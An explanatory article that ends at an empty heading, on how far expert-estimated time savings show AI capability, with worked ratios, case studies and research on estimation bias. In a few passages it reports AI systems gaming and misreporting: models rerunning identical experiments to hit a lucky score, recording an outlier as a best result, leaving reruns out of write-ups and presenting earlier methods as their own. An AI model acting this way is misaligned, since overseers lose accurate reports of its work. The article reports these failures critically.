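# How trustworthy are expert-estimated time savings as evidence of AI capability?

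## What a claim about time saved by AI asserts

An expert-estimated time saving is a judgment about how much longer a piece of work would have taken without artificial intelligence (AI). The person who did the work usually makes the estimate, but sometimes a specialist in the same field does, and lately another AI system often does, by reading a record of the work. AI companies publish these estimates to describe what their products do for customers and their own staff. Economists use them to project productivity, and people who study AI risk use them to guess how much AI has begun to speed up its own development. The estimates are popular because measuring the time directly would require someone to redo the work without AI, which takes at least as much time as the AI saved.

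A typical claim is that a task took an hour with AI and would otherwise have taken a week. The hour can be timed, but the week is a counterfactual time, meaning the time the same work would have taken without AI. It remains an estimate unless someone also does the work that way.

In January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a three-paragraph description of a system for coordinating many AI agents. Dogan's team had been working on the problem since the previous year. "It generated what we built last year in an hour," Dogan wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on a programming blog. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team …* (2026) later added a clarification to its story. Google had built several versions over the year without a clear winner, Claude Code had produced a toy version,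 and coding agents could do this when prompted with the best ideas that had survived. Both durations may well be right, but they cover different work, because part of the year went into finding out what to build and Claude Code was given the result.

Other claims vary in how much they specify. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) put the saving in its headline and the continuing need for human oversight underneath. OpenAI described a summer pilot with researchers more carefully. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), participants estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. This is still an estimate, but it specifies that the unassisted work would have had to be of the same quality.

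### One ratio in several forms

The speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. Many sources report time savings instead, the share of the unassisted time that disappears:

speedup factor = time without AI ÷ time with AI

time savings = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

so that the speedup factor equals 1 ÷ (1 − time savings). Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), for example, gives an average saving of about 80% across 100,000 conversations with its Claude models, which is the same claim as a speedup of 5×.

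| Wording of the claim | Time savings | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| An hour instead of a 40-hour week | 97.5% | 40× |
| AI cuts the time by 80% | 80% | 5× |
| The work would have taken twice as long | 50% | 2× |
| The work took 19% longer with AI | −19% | 0.84× |

A modest error in a large percentage saving becomes a very large error in the speedup. Going from 80% to 90% saved doubles the speedup from 5× to 10×, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again. The speedup also depends on how the original time is counted. If a job that took a week takes an hour with AI, the speedup is 40× in working hours or 168× in calendar hours, but only 6× if the job spent most of that week waiting and took six hours of work.

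An average speedup is also ambiguous because it depends on how the average is taken. If AI cuts one ten-hour task to an hour and leaves another unchanged, the mean of the two speedups is 5.5×, but the total falls from twenty hours to eleven, a speedup of 1.8×. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found a smaller discrepancy in data from a 2025 trial with software developers. Across the same 246 tasks, work took 19% longer with AI by the geometric mean of the ratios and 24% longer by expected hours. Managers who want to know how AI changed the total time spent need the comparison of hours.

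### Whose week, and which hour

The claim that a task "would have taken a week" without AI leaves open who would have done the work. Anthropic asked Claude how long a "human professional" would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, specified an experienced software engineer with full context when it analyzed its own staff's Claude Code sessions. Both describe a generic worker, and the actual user seldom fits that description. METR's staff mostly do tasks they specialize in and would have been quicker than the imagined engineer, so the estimate overstates how much time they personally saved.

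For a beginner, the error goes in the opposite direction. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) mentions software projects that would have taken a beginner months and that coding agents can now complete. A professional might have needed a small fraction of that time. Both times are legitimate counterfactuals, but the beginner's measures how much the tool helped the beginner, while the professional's measures how much skilled labor the result would otherwise have required. Unless a claimed speedup specifies the worker, readers can mistake one measure for the other.

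The time saved also depends on whether the estimate includes reviewing and redoing the AI's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times faster, taking about four and a half minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and graders preferred the model's version to the human's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the whole task whenever the model's version is not preferred, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the speedup falls from 90× to 1.12×. If the expert instead asks the model again after each failure, the speedup is 1.39×.

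The low figures probably understate the speedup, because a losing draft can still be useful. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losses, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore estimates the speedup for a range of repair times, from 1.12× if every failed draft needs a full redo to 3.56× if none needs any repair. As long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a flawless model working instantly could not make this workflow more than about 3.7 times faster.

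Workers can finish faster by skipping the review of the AI's output. Lijo imagines two analysts preparing a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked and finishes in six. The measured speedups are 2.6× and 15×, but the faster analyst has left two errors for someone else to find. Whether skipping the review saves time overall depends on how long those errors take to fix. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

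Estimates of time saved can easily overlook waiting and failure. Anthropic could not see what people did outside the chat to check or refine Claude's answers, and acknowledges that its estimated savings may therefore be too high. METR counted only the ten-minute windows in which a staff member typed something, which leaves out longer waits while the agent worked alone. That seems fair if the person did something else during the wait, but too generous if they sat watching. When a user rejected the work, METR credited it with no unassisted minutes but still counted the time spent prompting for it, so failures appropriately lower the ratio of unassisted to assisted time. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's own productivity estimate fell by half once the company accounted for tasks at which Claude fails.

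### Speed and value

Even a perfectly measured speedup on each task isn't enough to tell how much more a person gets done, because that also depends on how they divide their time. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding, which AI makes four times as fast, and four hours in meetings, which it doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same work would take 16 hours of coding and 4 hours of meetings. The researcher therefore does in 8 hours what would have taken 20, an overall speedup of 2.5× rather than 4×.

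If the researcher's workday before AI was also half coding and half meetings, the same 4× speedup cuts the four hours of coding to one and leaves the meetings unchanged. The eight-hour day then takes five hours, a speedup of 1.6×. The tool and the researcher are the same in both calculations. The results differ because the researcher now writes four times as much code as before, and the 2.5× figure counts all of it at the hours it would have taken without AI, although the researcher never chose to spend that many hours on it.

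Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the general formula for the old day. If AI speeds up a share *s* of it by a factor *β*, the whole day speeds up by 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*β*). For today's work, where *s* is the share of the present day, the ratio is (1 − *s*) + *sβ*. The gap between the two ratios grows quickly as the tools improve. If coding became a hundred times faster and the researcher still spent half the day on it, redoing today's work without AI would take about 50 times as long. The speedup for the old day could not exceed 2×, because its four hours of meetings would remain.

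An employer would presumably rather know how much more valuable the day's total output has become, which is called value uplift. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) shows that under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift lies between the two speed figures. The note's worked example treats value as the square root of the product of the two outputs. By that rule, if the researcher's meetings are unchanged and the amount of code quadruples, the day is worth twice as much, which falls between the speed figures of 1.6× and 2.5×. A different rule would put value uplift elsewhere in that range. This result also assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it and correctly judge how much AI speeds up each task. If someone overestimates how much AI helps, or codes with it because it is fun, their value uplift can fall outside the range.

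A speedup can differ from the value gained because of task substitution, in which people take on work that AI has made quick but that would not have been worth doing otherwise. METR's researchers call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham gives a personal example. Five minutes a day with ChatGPT might replace eight hours of literature review, a speedup of roughly 100×, so the working day would nominally contain sixteen hours of work. Cunningham guesses that the real gain is much lower than a doubling, because few of those reviews would have happened if each had taken eight hours. The same doubt applies to any promise to cut literature reviews from weeks to hours, because the gain depends on how many of them anyone would have spent weeks on.

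Substitution isn't rare. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. In a February update on its trials with developers, METR (2026) reports that some participants had begun to choose different types of tasks to suit the AI, and that the quality of the finished work also differed for some. Substitution may also help explain why the technical workers in METR's early-2026 survey reported a median speed gain of 3× but value gains of only 1.4× to 2×. Speed figures can also miss value when AI makes possible an important task that nobody could have attempted before.

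### What "uplift" can mean for a company

Forecasters care more about AI's effect on a whole AI company than on one researcher's day. At the company level, "uplift" can refer to quantities that differ widely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out the main ones.

Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to match without AI the benefit they get from it. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be to match that benefit without AI, if the new people had similar skill and knowledge. Quadrupling the staff helps much less than making everyone work four times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others and larger teams spend more time coordinating. Current work acceleration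 is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. For the researcher above, it is the 2.5× figure, which includes all the extra code that took little effort to produce with AI.

Another measure is the share of work done by AI, such as the fraction of code it writes. If AI does 90% of the work, people are ten times as productive only if the remaining 10% takes 10% of the original time and AI's part takes none of their time. Engineers who write almost no code by hand can still spend the day deciding what to build and reading the code AI produces. Much of the argument over a 4× productivity figure from Anthropic has been about which of these measures the company meant.

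Counts of output need a similar conversion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much that would increase research output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the new code is as useful and concise as the old, a simple economic model gives a gain of the square root of eight, or about 2.8×. The gain would be smaller if the new code is more verbose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and correcting for a figure near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2×. The estimate would fall further if the new code is barely useful, and rise if AI also helps with tasks other than coding. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5×, and notes that colleagues at METR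 disagree with the assumptions. All of these estimates are well below the eightfold increase in code.

### Why time saved is only indirect evidence of capability

*GDPval* shows that a time ratio can be a misleading measure of ability. If we count only the minutes the model runs, GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the experts and GPT-5 only 90 times faster. Yet graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in 12.5% of comparisons, against 39% for GPT-5. The weaker model looks more than three times better because it finishes sooner. The order reverses only when Patwardhan and colleagues add the time for review and rework, which brings GPT-4o to 0.87×, slower than doing the job unaided, and GPT-5 to 1.12×.

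The time saved depends on the user about as much as on the model. The seven METR staff members all used Claude Code in the same month, January 2026, yet their estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. The estimates are rough, but noise probably doesn't explain all of so wide a range. The person with the highest estimate ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A higher figure next year could therefore reflect a better model, or more people having learned to work as that person did.

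People also mostly choose to use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed, so a record of use contains few of the tasks at which it would have failed. A small saving does not necessarily mean that the system is weak. Claude estimated a time saving of only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which Anthropic attributes to experts already being quick at the task.

### Where the time without AI comes from

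Most published figures take the missing duration from one of three sources. The worker may supply it, as Dogan and the researchers in OpenAI's pilot did. Workers know their own pace and what the job involved, but they are also judging their own performance and often a tool they like. An outside expert may instead estimate from the finished result how long it would take to produce, usually without having seen the false starts. *GDPval* combines elements of both, since experts reported how long their own real tasks had taken, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the times and corrected errors.

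The remaining source of estimates is an AI model. Anthropic had Claude read the conversations and estimate both durations, and METR used GPT-5 to estimate the unassisted time. Having people rate 100,000 conversations would be expensive, so this method can cover work that experts never will. But the model has only the transcript to work from, and in Anthropic's case Claude was estimating how much time Claude had saved.

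Instead of relying on estimates, researchers can pay people to do the task without AI and time them, which gives a human baseline. They can also run a randomized trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people may use AI. A trial that assigns each task to one condition gives the average difference in time between the two groups of tasks. It can't show how long a particular task would have taken under the other condition, because anyone who repeats a task has already learned from doing it once. If Google's engineers rebuilt their system by hand to time the work, they would start with what they learned in the first year.

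## Expert estimates of how long a result would have taken without AI

When nobody redoes the work by hand, a researcher or company usually shows the finished, AI-assisted result to an expert in the field and asks how long it would have taken without AI. The answer depends heavily on which expert they ask and how much of the work that expert has seen. Experts who know that an AI produced the result may be impressed, or may look for faults. The question also has to specify how good the human version must be, because matching a report with its mistakes left in takes less time than producing one good enough to publish.

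### Kosmos and the six-month run

Edison Scientific, a spinout of the research lab FutureHouse, released a system called Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad research question, and it spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data and searching the literature in repeated cycles before writing up its findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, reported that a run of 20 cycles did work that would have taken collaborating scientists 6.14 months on average.

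Seven scientists supplied that estimate. Each gave Edison a research objective, Edison ran Kosmos on it, and the scientist read the resulting report and answered questions. Edison first asked for a comparable claim from the scientist's own past work and how long it had taken to reach once the data were in. The scientist then counted the findings in the report that seemed valuable. For the main question, the scientist imagined that the data had reached their lab on January 1 and estimated how long the lab would typically take, without AI tools, to generate "findings like those in the report", including the time for reading, having ideas and running analyses.

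This question is more careful than most of its kind. Recalling a real project gives the scientists something to compare with, and Edison made clear that time spent having ideas counts. The scientists also judged shorter runs blind, and their estimates roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so their estimates depended on something in the reports, though possibly just their length.

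But the scientists knew that an AI had done the work, and several of the academics who evaluated Kosmos's output are authors of the paper. The wording also doesn't specify whether the lab's version may contain the same mistakes. Edison asked for elapsed calendar time and, separately, for the number of full-time employees, but the launch announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), presents the figure as six months of work by a PhD or postdoctoral scientist. Six calendar months equal six months of labor only if one person works full-time on the project. They equal three months if that person works half-time, and twelve if two people work full-time.

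The average is also imprecise, because it comes from only seven answers with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months, without accounting for any errors that all seven people share. Rodriques and Hinks concede that "Human estimates of time saved are intrinsically suspect", and they offer two other figures in support.

| Route to the figure | Time without AI | What went into it |
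|---|---|---|
| Survey of seven collaborators | 6.14 months | Their judgment after reading the report |
| Tally of what Kosmos did | 4.1 months | 15 minutes per paper, 2 hours per analysis |
| Human projects whose findings Kosmos reproduced | About 4 months each | How long the original work took |

An average Kosmos run covers 1,500 papers and 166 data analyses. At Edison's rates, the papers would take a person 375 hours and the analyses 332, for a total of 707 hours, or 4.1 months of 174 working hours each. This total counts everything Kosmos did, but a person might have needed far less of it. A scientist who could reach the same finding with a tenth of the papers and a quarter of the analyses would need about 120 hours, or three weeks.

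Edison Scientific later wrote that what it now calls "Legacy Kosmos" responded to a question about taking two Claritins in one day by building a complex pharmacokinetic model from patents and clinical trials. That would count as many hours of expert work, although a pharmacist could have answered the question in a minute.

Kosmos reproduced three findings that human teams had already made. These human projects are better evidence, because people really did spend months on them. But Rodriques and Hinks ask what fraction of the scientists' time went into the work during those months. Kosmos also started with a prepared dataset and a question that people had already narrowed. In a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice, Kosmos was told in its prompt that the protection occurs only when the animals' temperature falls, and was asked which metabolic changes might explain it. In another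 case, the preprint with the answer appeared before the training cutoff of the models inside Kosmos, so they may have learned the answer in training, although Kosmos didn't open the preprint during the run.

None of these figures accounts for errors in the reports. To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three representative reports and asked scientists to check them through their own analysis or the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, with rates of 85.5% for statements about the data, 82.1% for statements about the literature, and only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results. A typical report contains three or four narratives of 25 claims each, so a reader should expect about 15 to 20 wrong claims without knowing which they are. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge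 that experts in the subject need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries.

The number gets repeated without these qualifications. FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* says Kosmos "can compress 6 months of research into a single day", which presents the average of seven judgments as a property of the product. If we take 6.14 months of working time and a 12-hour run literally, the speedup is 89×, but this excludes the time scientists spend preparing the data and checking the output.

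### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing baseline

An estimate is less of a guess if someone has timed people on a similar task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such estimate. Unnamed outside testers gave an early version of the model a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind that solution, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Nobody had timed a person finding those insights, but the testers had a human baseline for a simplified version of the task. From that baseline, they estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to think of the four insights, test them and implement them.

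Extrapolating from the simplified task to the full one still requires judgment, and the estimate covers only the parts that the model got right. Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight and did not complete the task. If that insight was much the hardest, an engineer might have needed another month for it, and the week's worth of work would be a small part of the job. However, the testers had little time to let the model run experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But the task suited AI unusually well, because it was clearly defined and the model could find out fairly quickly whether an idea worked. The model might do much worse on a week-long task without such quick feedback.

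In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, credit became harder to assign once Anthropic had pieced together the full timeline.

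This matters for time estimates because the person who specified the approach may already have done the slow part. An engineer who hands over a worked-out plan for a week's worth of experiments saves that week, but not the months that led to the plan. Similarly, Claude Code rebuilt the Google system in an hour, but it worked from ideas that had survived a year of trials.

Anthropic admits that the follow-up has its own bias. The company looked into claims of large contributions, so it was more likely to find exaggeration than overlooked contributions. It also had a use for the result, which it cites as one reason to think AI was not yet doubling the pace of its progress.

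### The 20 person-years of seL4

Sometimes the estimate of how long the work would take without AI comes from a past project instead of an expert's judgment. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof shows by logic that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, and a separate program checks each step. To indicate how much work verification used to take, Anthropic cited seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify.

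People actually spent those 20 years, so the number is better than a guess. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. But the seL4 team proved something much stronger than Claude did. They showed that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, and they had to write that specification as well. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, Claude's proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the programs compute the right answer.

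In other respects Claude's job was larger, since it covered 123 libraries and sometimes required patching bugs first. The seL4 team, which finished its proof in 2009, also had to develop methods and tools that later projects could build on. So it makes no sense to multiply 20 person-years by 123, or to divide 20 person-years by the time Claude took. The relevant counterfactual is how long today's verification engineers would need to prove the same properties of the same libraries, and the seL4 figure doesn't measure that.

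The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of precedent. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists another landmark, the verified C compiler CompCert, at about 3 person-years. A company that compared its work with CompCert instead of seL4 would reduce the human time in its ratio almost sevenfold.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* comes closer to a proper comparison, because it estimates human time for the same task the AI performed and reports how much people contributed. Models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook on machine-checked proof. People solved six extremely difficult statements by hand in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people working alone would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the verification. These estimates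 are still the developer's own, though, and the two person-days don't include building the software that made the task possible.

Unlike Kosmos's reports, formal proofs are checked automatically for validity, so people can concentrate on whether the proved property is the one they wanted.

### Failed runs and showcase results

An estimate for one successful result can't show how much time a tool saves unless we also know how often the tool fails. The research institute Ai2, on its page for AutoDiscovery, a system that explores datasets, quotes a biostatistician as saying that "weeks or months of manual exploratory modeling were done in a single day". That may well be accurate for this scientist, but Ai2 chose whom to quote, and a scientist who got nothing useful would be unlikely to appear on a product page.

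Edison is fairly open about its unsuccessful runs, but the six-month figure doesn't account for them. Rodriques and Hinks write that they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective, and that it often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. For a finding about the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles but preferred the more cohesive account from the eighth cycle. They wrote new titles and summaries by hand, and Kosmos generated the final report from those.

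Suppose a scientist needs two working days to check each report. If every report replaces 6.14 months of work, or about 134 working days, the speedup is 67×. If only one in five is worth keeping, the scientist spends ten days checking reports for each useful one, and the speedup falls to 13×. A scientist who is asked about the one good report has no way of knowing about the other four.

AI-written papers that pass peer review raise the same problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that generating a paper is cheap. A developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the failures. One of three manuscripts by The AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. We can interpret that success only because the developers disclosed all three submissions.

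### Output that experts reject

Kirgis and colleagues chose their tasks in advance and reported the results. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data a model receives. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, which are both rejection scores.

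The agents had nevertheless reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, with almost no human help on the engineering. Anyone who converted this work into human hours, as Edison did with Kosmos, would presumably arrive at weeks or months of expert labor. But the agents hadn't answered the questions. They began with reasonable hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and wrote up negative results that the evidence didn't support. A competent researcher would not have written these papers, so it makes little sense to estimate how long one would have taken to write them.

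Both reviewers were impressed by the papers' literature reviews and found a few minor results of interest, so a researcher might have saved some time on those parts. The grading has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, either of which could have made them harsher. There were only two papers, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon set off runaway self-improvement.

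Harsh grading alone does not easily explain the result, however. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

A write-up can also make the achievement look larger than it was. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5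 achieved no improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure may understate what the underlying model can do.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail as if they were new, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. An expert who used these write-ups to estimate the human time would include time for an invention that the models had not made. Owen and Bye could correct these accounts because they had the logs, but an expert who sees only a finished result could not.

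Anthropic's examples of Mythos Preview's failures are similar. After one optimization task, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded an outlier as a new best. In another session, it wrote a long technical tutorial with interactive figures. The user found four factual errors in it, some after asking for a fact check. A tutorial like that looks like several days' work, and a reader can find the errors only by spending time on it.

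### When a rough estimate is enough

If we rejected all such estimates and accepted only measured baselines, we would have evidence mostly about short tasks. Nobody is likely to pay a lab to spend six months repeating a Kosmos run by hand, or pay engineers to prove again what Claude has proved, so a careful estimate may be the only evidence available for long tasks.

A very large estimated speedup can also be far too high and still mean that AI saved time. People sometimes misjudge durations badly, and an expert who overstates the time without AI threefold also overstates the speedup threefold. If an hour with AI is said to have replaced a 40-hour week, correcting for that error still leaves a speedup of about 13×. The same correction reduces a claimed speedup of 1.5× to 0.5×, which is a slowdown.

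Kosmos shows that a large estimated speedup can withstand one large error, but not necessarily two. The survey, the tally and the human projects give estimates of four to six months for the work. If the real figure is only one month, a 12-hour run is still 14.5 times faster. But if a scientist also needs two weeks to check the report, the total time with AI is 92 hours and the speedup drops below 2×.

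A large ratio doesn't help either if the estimate describes the wrong work. An estimate that a task would take an engineer a week doesn't measure Mythos Preview's contribution if a person had already found the approach, and an estimate of 20 person-years doesn't apply to a proof that establishes much less than the estimate assumed. For research, it makes sense to ask whether an expert would accept the result before asking how long it would have taken. Answering the first question also takes far less time than redoing the work. Reviewing the agents' papers in depth took days, whereas the original authors had spent months on their own papers. Since the reviews ended in two rejections, there was no six-month saving to estimate.

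## How accurately people judge the length of work

Even when a result is good enough to accept, the estimated saving depends on how well people judge the length of work. Psychologists and software researchers studied this for decades before AI assistants existed, and could usually check people's estimates, because the same people then did the work. They often found that people underestimate large jobs. If people also underestimate the work they now hand to AI, their estimates understate the time AI saves. Whether they do depends on why people underestimate.

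### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to believe their own project will go as planned, even though they know most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this in five studies of students. In one, students close to finishing an honors thesis predicted they would submit it in 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. When asked to assume everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, which was still about a week too early, though with so few students that gap could be due to chance.

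To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting it done, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about what might go wrong. Reminding students of past projects did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when students also predicted when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen. Their individual predictions were still as far off as before, but were about as likely to be too late as too early.

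The scientists in Edison Scientific's Kosmos survey also recalled a past project before estimating. This may have made their estimates less optimistic, but individual estimates could still be inaccurate.

The planning fallacy applies less directly to working hours, because Buehler and colleagues recorded when students finished, not how long they worked. One assignment took about an hour of work, but students predicted they would finish it in 5.5 days and took 6.8, so they mostly misjudged when they would get around to it. Someone who estimates working hours rather than calendar months avoids much of this error.

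People who judge someone else's work can instead overestimate how long it will take. Buehler and colleagues gave other students information about the people doing that assignment, such as their plans or their past record. These observers expected it to take 8.5 days, which was longer than it took. An outside expert might similarly overestimate how long a colleague would have needed without AI.

But outsiders can also be too optimistic. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book that reviews the research, describes a study of teams building a Lego model. Pairs needed 36 minutes of total labor, while teams of four needed 53 because more people had to coordinate. Students outside the teams expected the larger teams to need less labor than the pairs, and underestimated the larger teams' time by more than half.

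### Misremembering past work

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed another explanation in 2005, that people do consult the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Roy and Christenfeld tested this in two experiments in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007). People misjudged past and future durations in similar ways, and stopped underestimating when the task was new to them. In one experiment, participants folded one, three or nine paper rabbits and then predicted how long three more would take. Those who had folded only one overestimated the time, while those who had folded more underestimated it.

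Accuracy also depends on the length of the task. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) found that people overestimate how long tasks of less than two minutes take and underestimate longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Their tasks lasted 15 minutes at most, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found a similar pattern in software development. People did not generally underestimate small tasks, while projects of at least 100 hours ran over their estimates by a median of about 20%.

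*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which people predicted a task's duration more accurately after being told how long it had actually taken them or others. People who estimate how long their work would have taken without AI rarely get this correction, because nobody did the work that way. A developer can therefore believe for years that AI saves four hours a day without finding out whether that is right.

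### Expert estimates in software

Software companies mostly estimate their projects by asking people who know the work. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. The consultancy Standish Group had reported an average cost overrun of 89%, far higher than the other surveys found.

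These overruns may exaggerate how optimistic the estimators were. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that a client who compares ten painters usually picks a cheap one, and so tends to pick one who has underestimated the job. Even if the ten estimates were right on average, the jobs that went ahead would mostly run over. Estimates of time saved by AI aren't selected for being low. If anything, companies and journalists pick out the largest, which favors people who overestimate how long the work takes without AI.

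Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that time estimates across all kinds of tasks were off by 20–30% on average, with no general tendency to be too low or too high. Estimates of how long work would have taken without AI are probably less accurate, because workers in an ordinary project can drop features or add polish until the time matches their estimate, which makes the estimate look better than it was. The recorded times are also less exact than they seem, because developers usually report their own times and round them (The Shape of Code, *When task time measurements are not reported by developers*, 2025).

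Experts estimate software development effort about as accurately as formulas designed for the purpose. Of the fifteen studies Jørgensen compared in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, five favored the experts, five favored the formulas, and five found no difference. In a later review, *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007), Jørgensen found that experts were more accurate on average in ten of sixteen studies.

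People who have done very similar work estimate better, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that general experience in a field adds little. In one study, pianists' estimates of a piece's length were 48% too high for pieces they had just learned and 19% too low for pieces they knew extremely well. Jørgensen reports that software maintainers who knew an application well had fewer problems with it but were no better at predicting their own work.

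The meaning of an expert's estimate is often unclear. In one study, 37% of software developers said their estimate was the time needed if nothing went wrong, 27% said it was the most likely time, and 22% did not know. An expert who assumes nothing would go wrong when estimating the time without AI will understate the speedup, because the time with AI includes any problems that occurred.

### Anchoring

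People's estimates also shift toward numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software professionals estimated the same task after learning how long the customer expected it to take and being told to ignore that figure. The last column of the table shows what the speedup would be if AI had done the task in 20 hours, an invented figure.

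| Customer's expectation | Median estimate | Speedup if AI took 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours | 8× |
| 800 hours | 300 hours | 15× |
| 40 hours | 100 hours | 5× |
| 4 hours | 60 hours | 3× |

The speedup for the same job could therefore be 3× or 15×, depending on a number everyone knew was irrelevant. Professionals in another study said the customer's expectation had influenced them little or not at all. The effect was somewhat weaker when researchers paid real companies for second opinions.

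Some anchors are harder to notice. Software professionals' median estimate for a medium-sized task was 195 hours if they had just estimated a large task and 95 hours if they had just estimated a small one. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours a given job required.

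Questions about AI contain anchors too. An expert who hears that a job took an hour with AI has a low number in mind, which should pull the estimate down. The anchor is high if the expert has just read that the tool does six months of research in a day.

### Why people might still overstate the speedup

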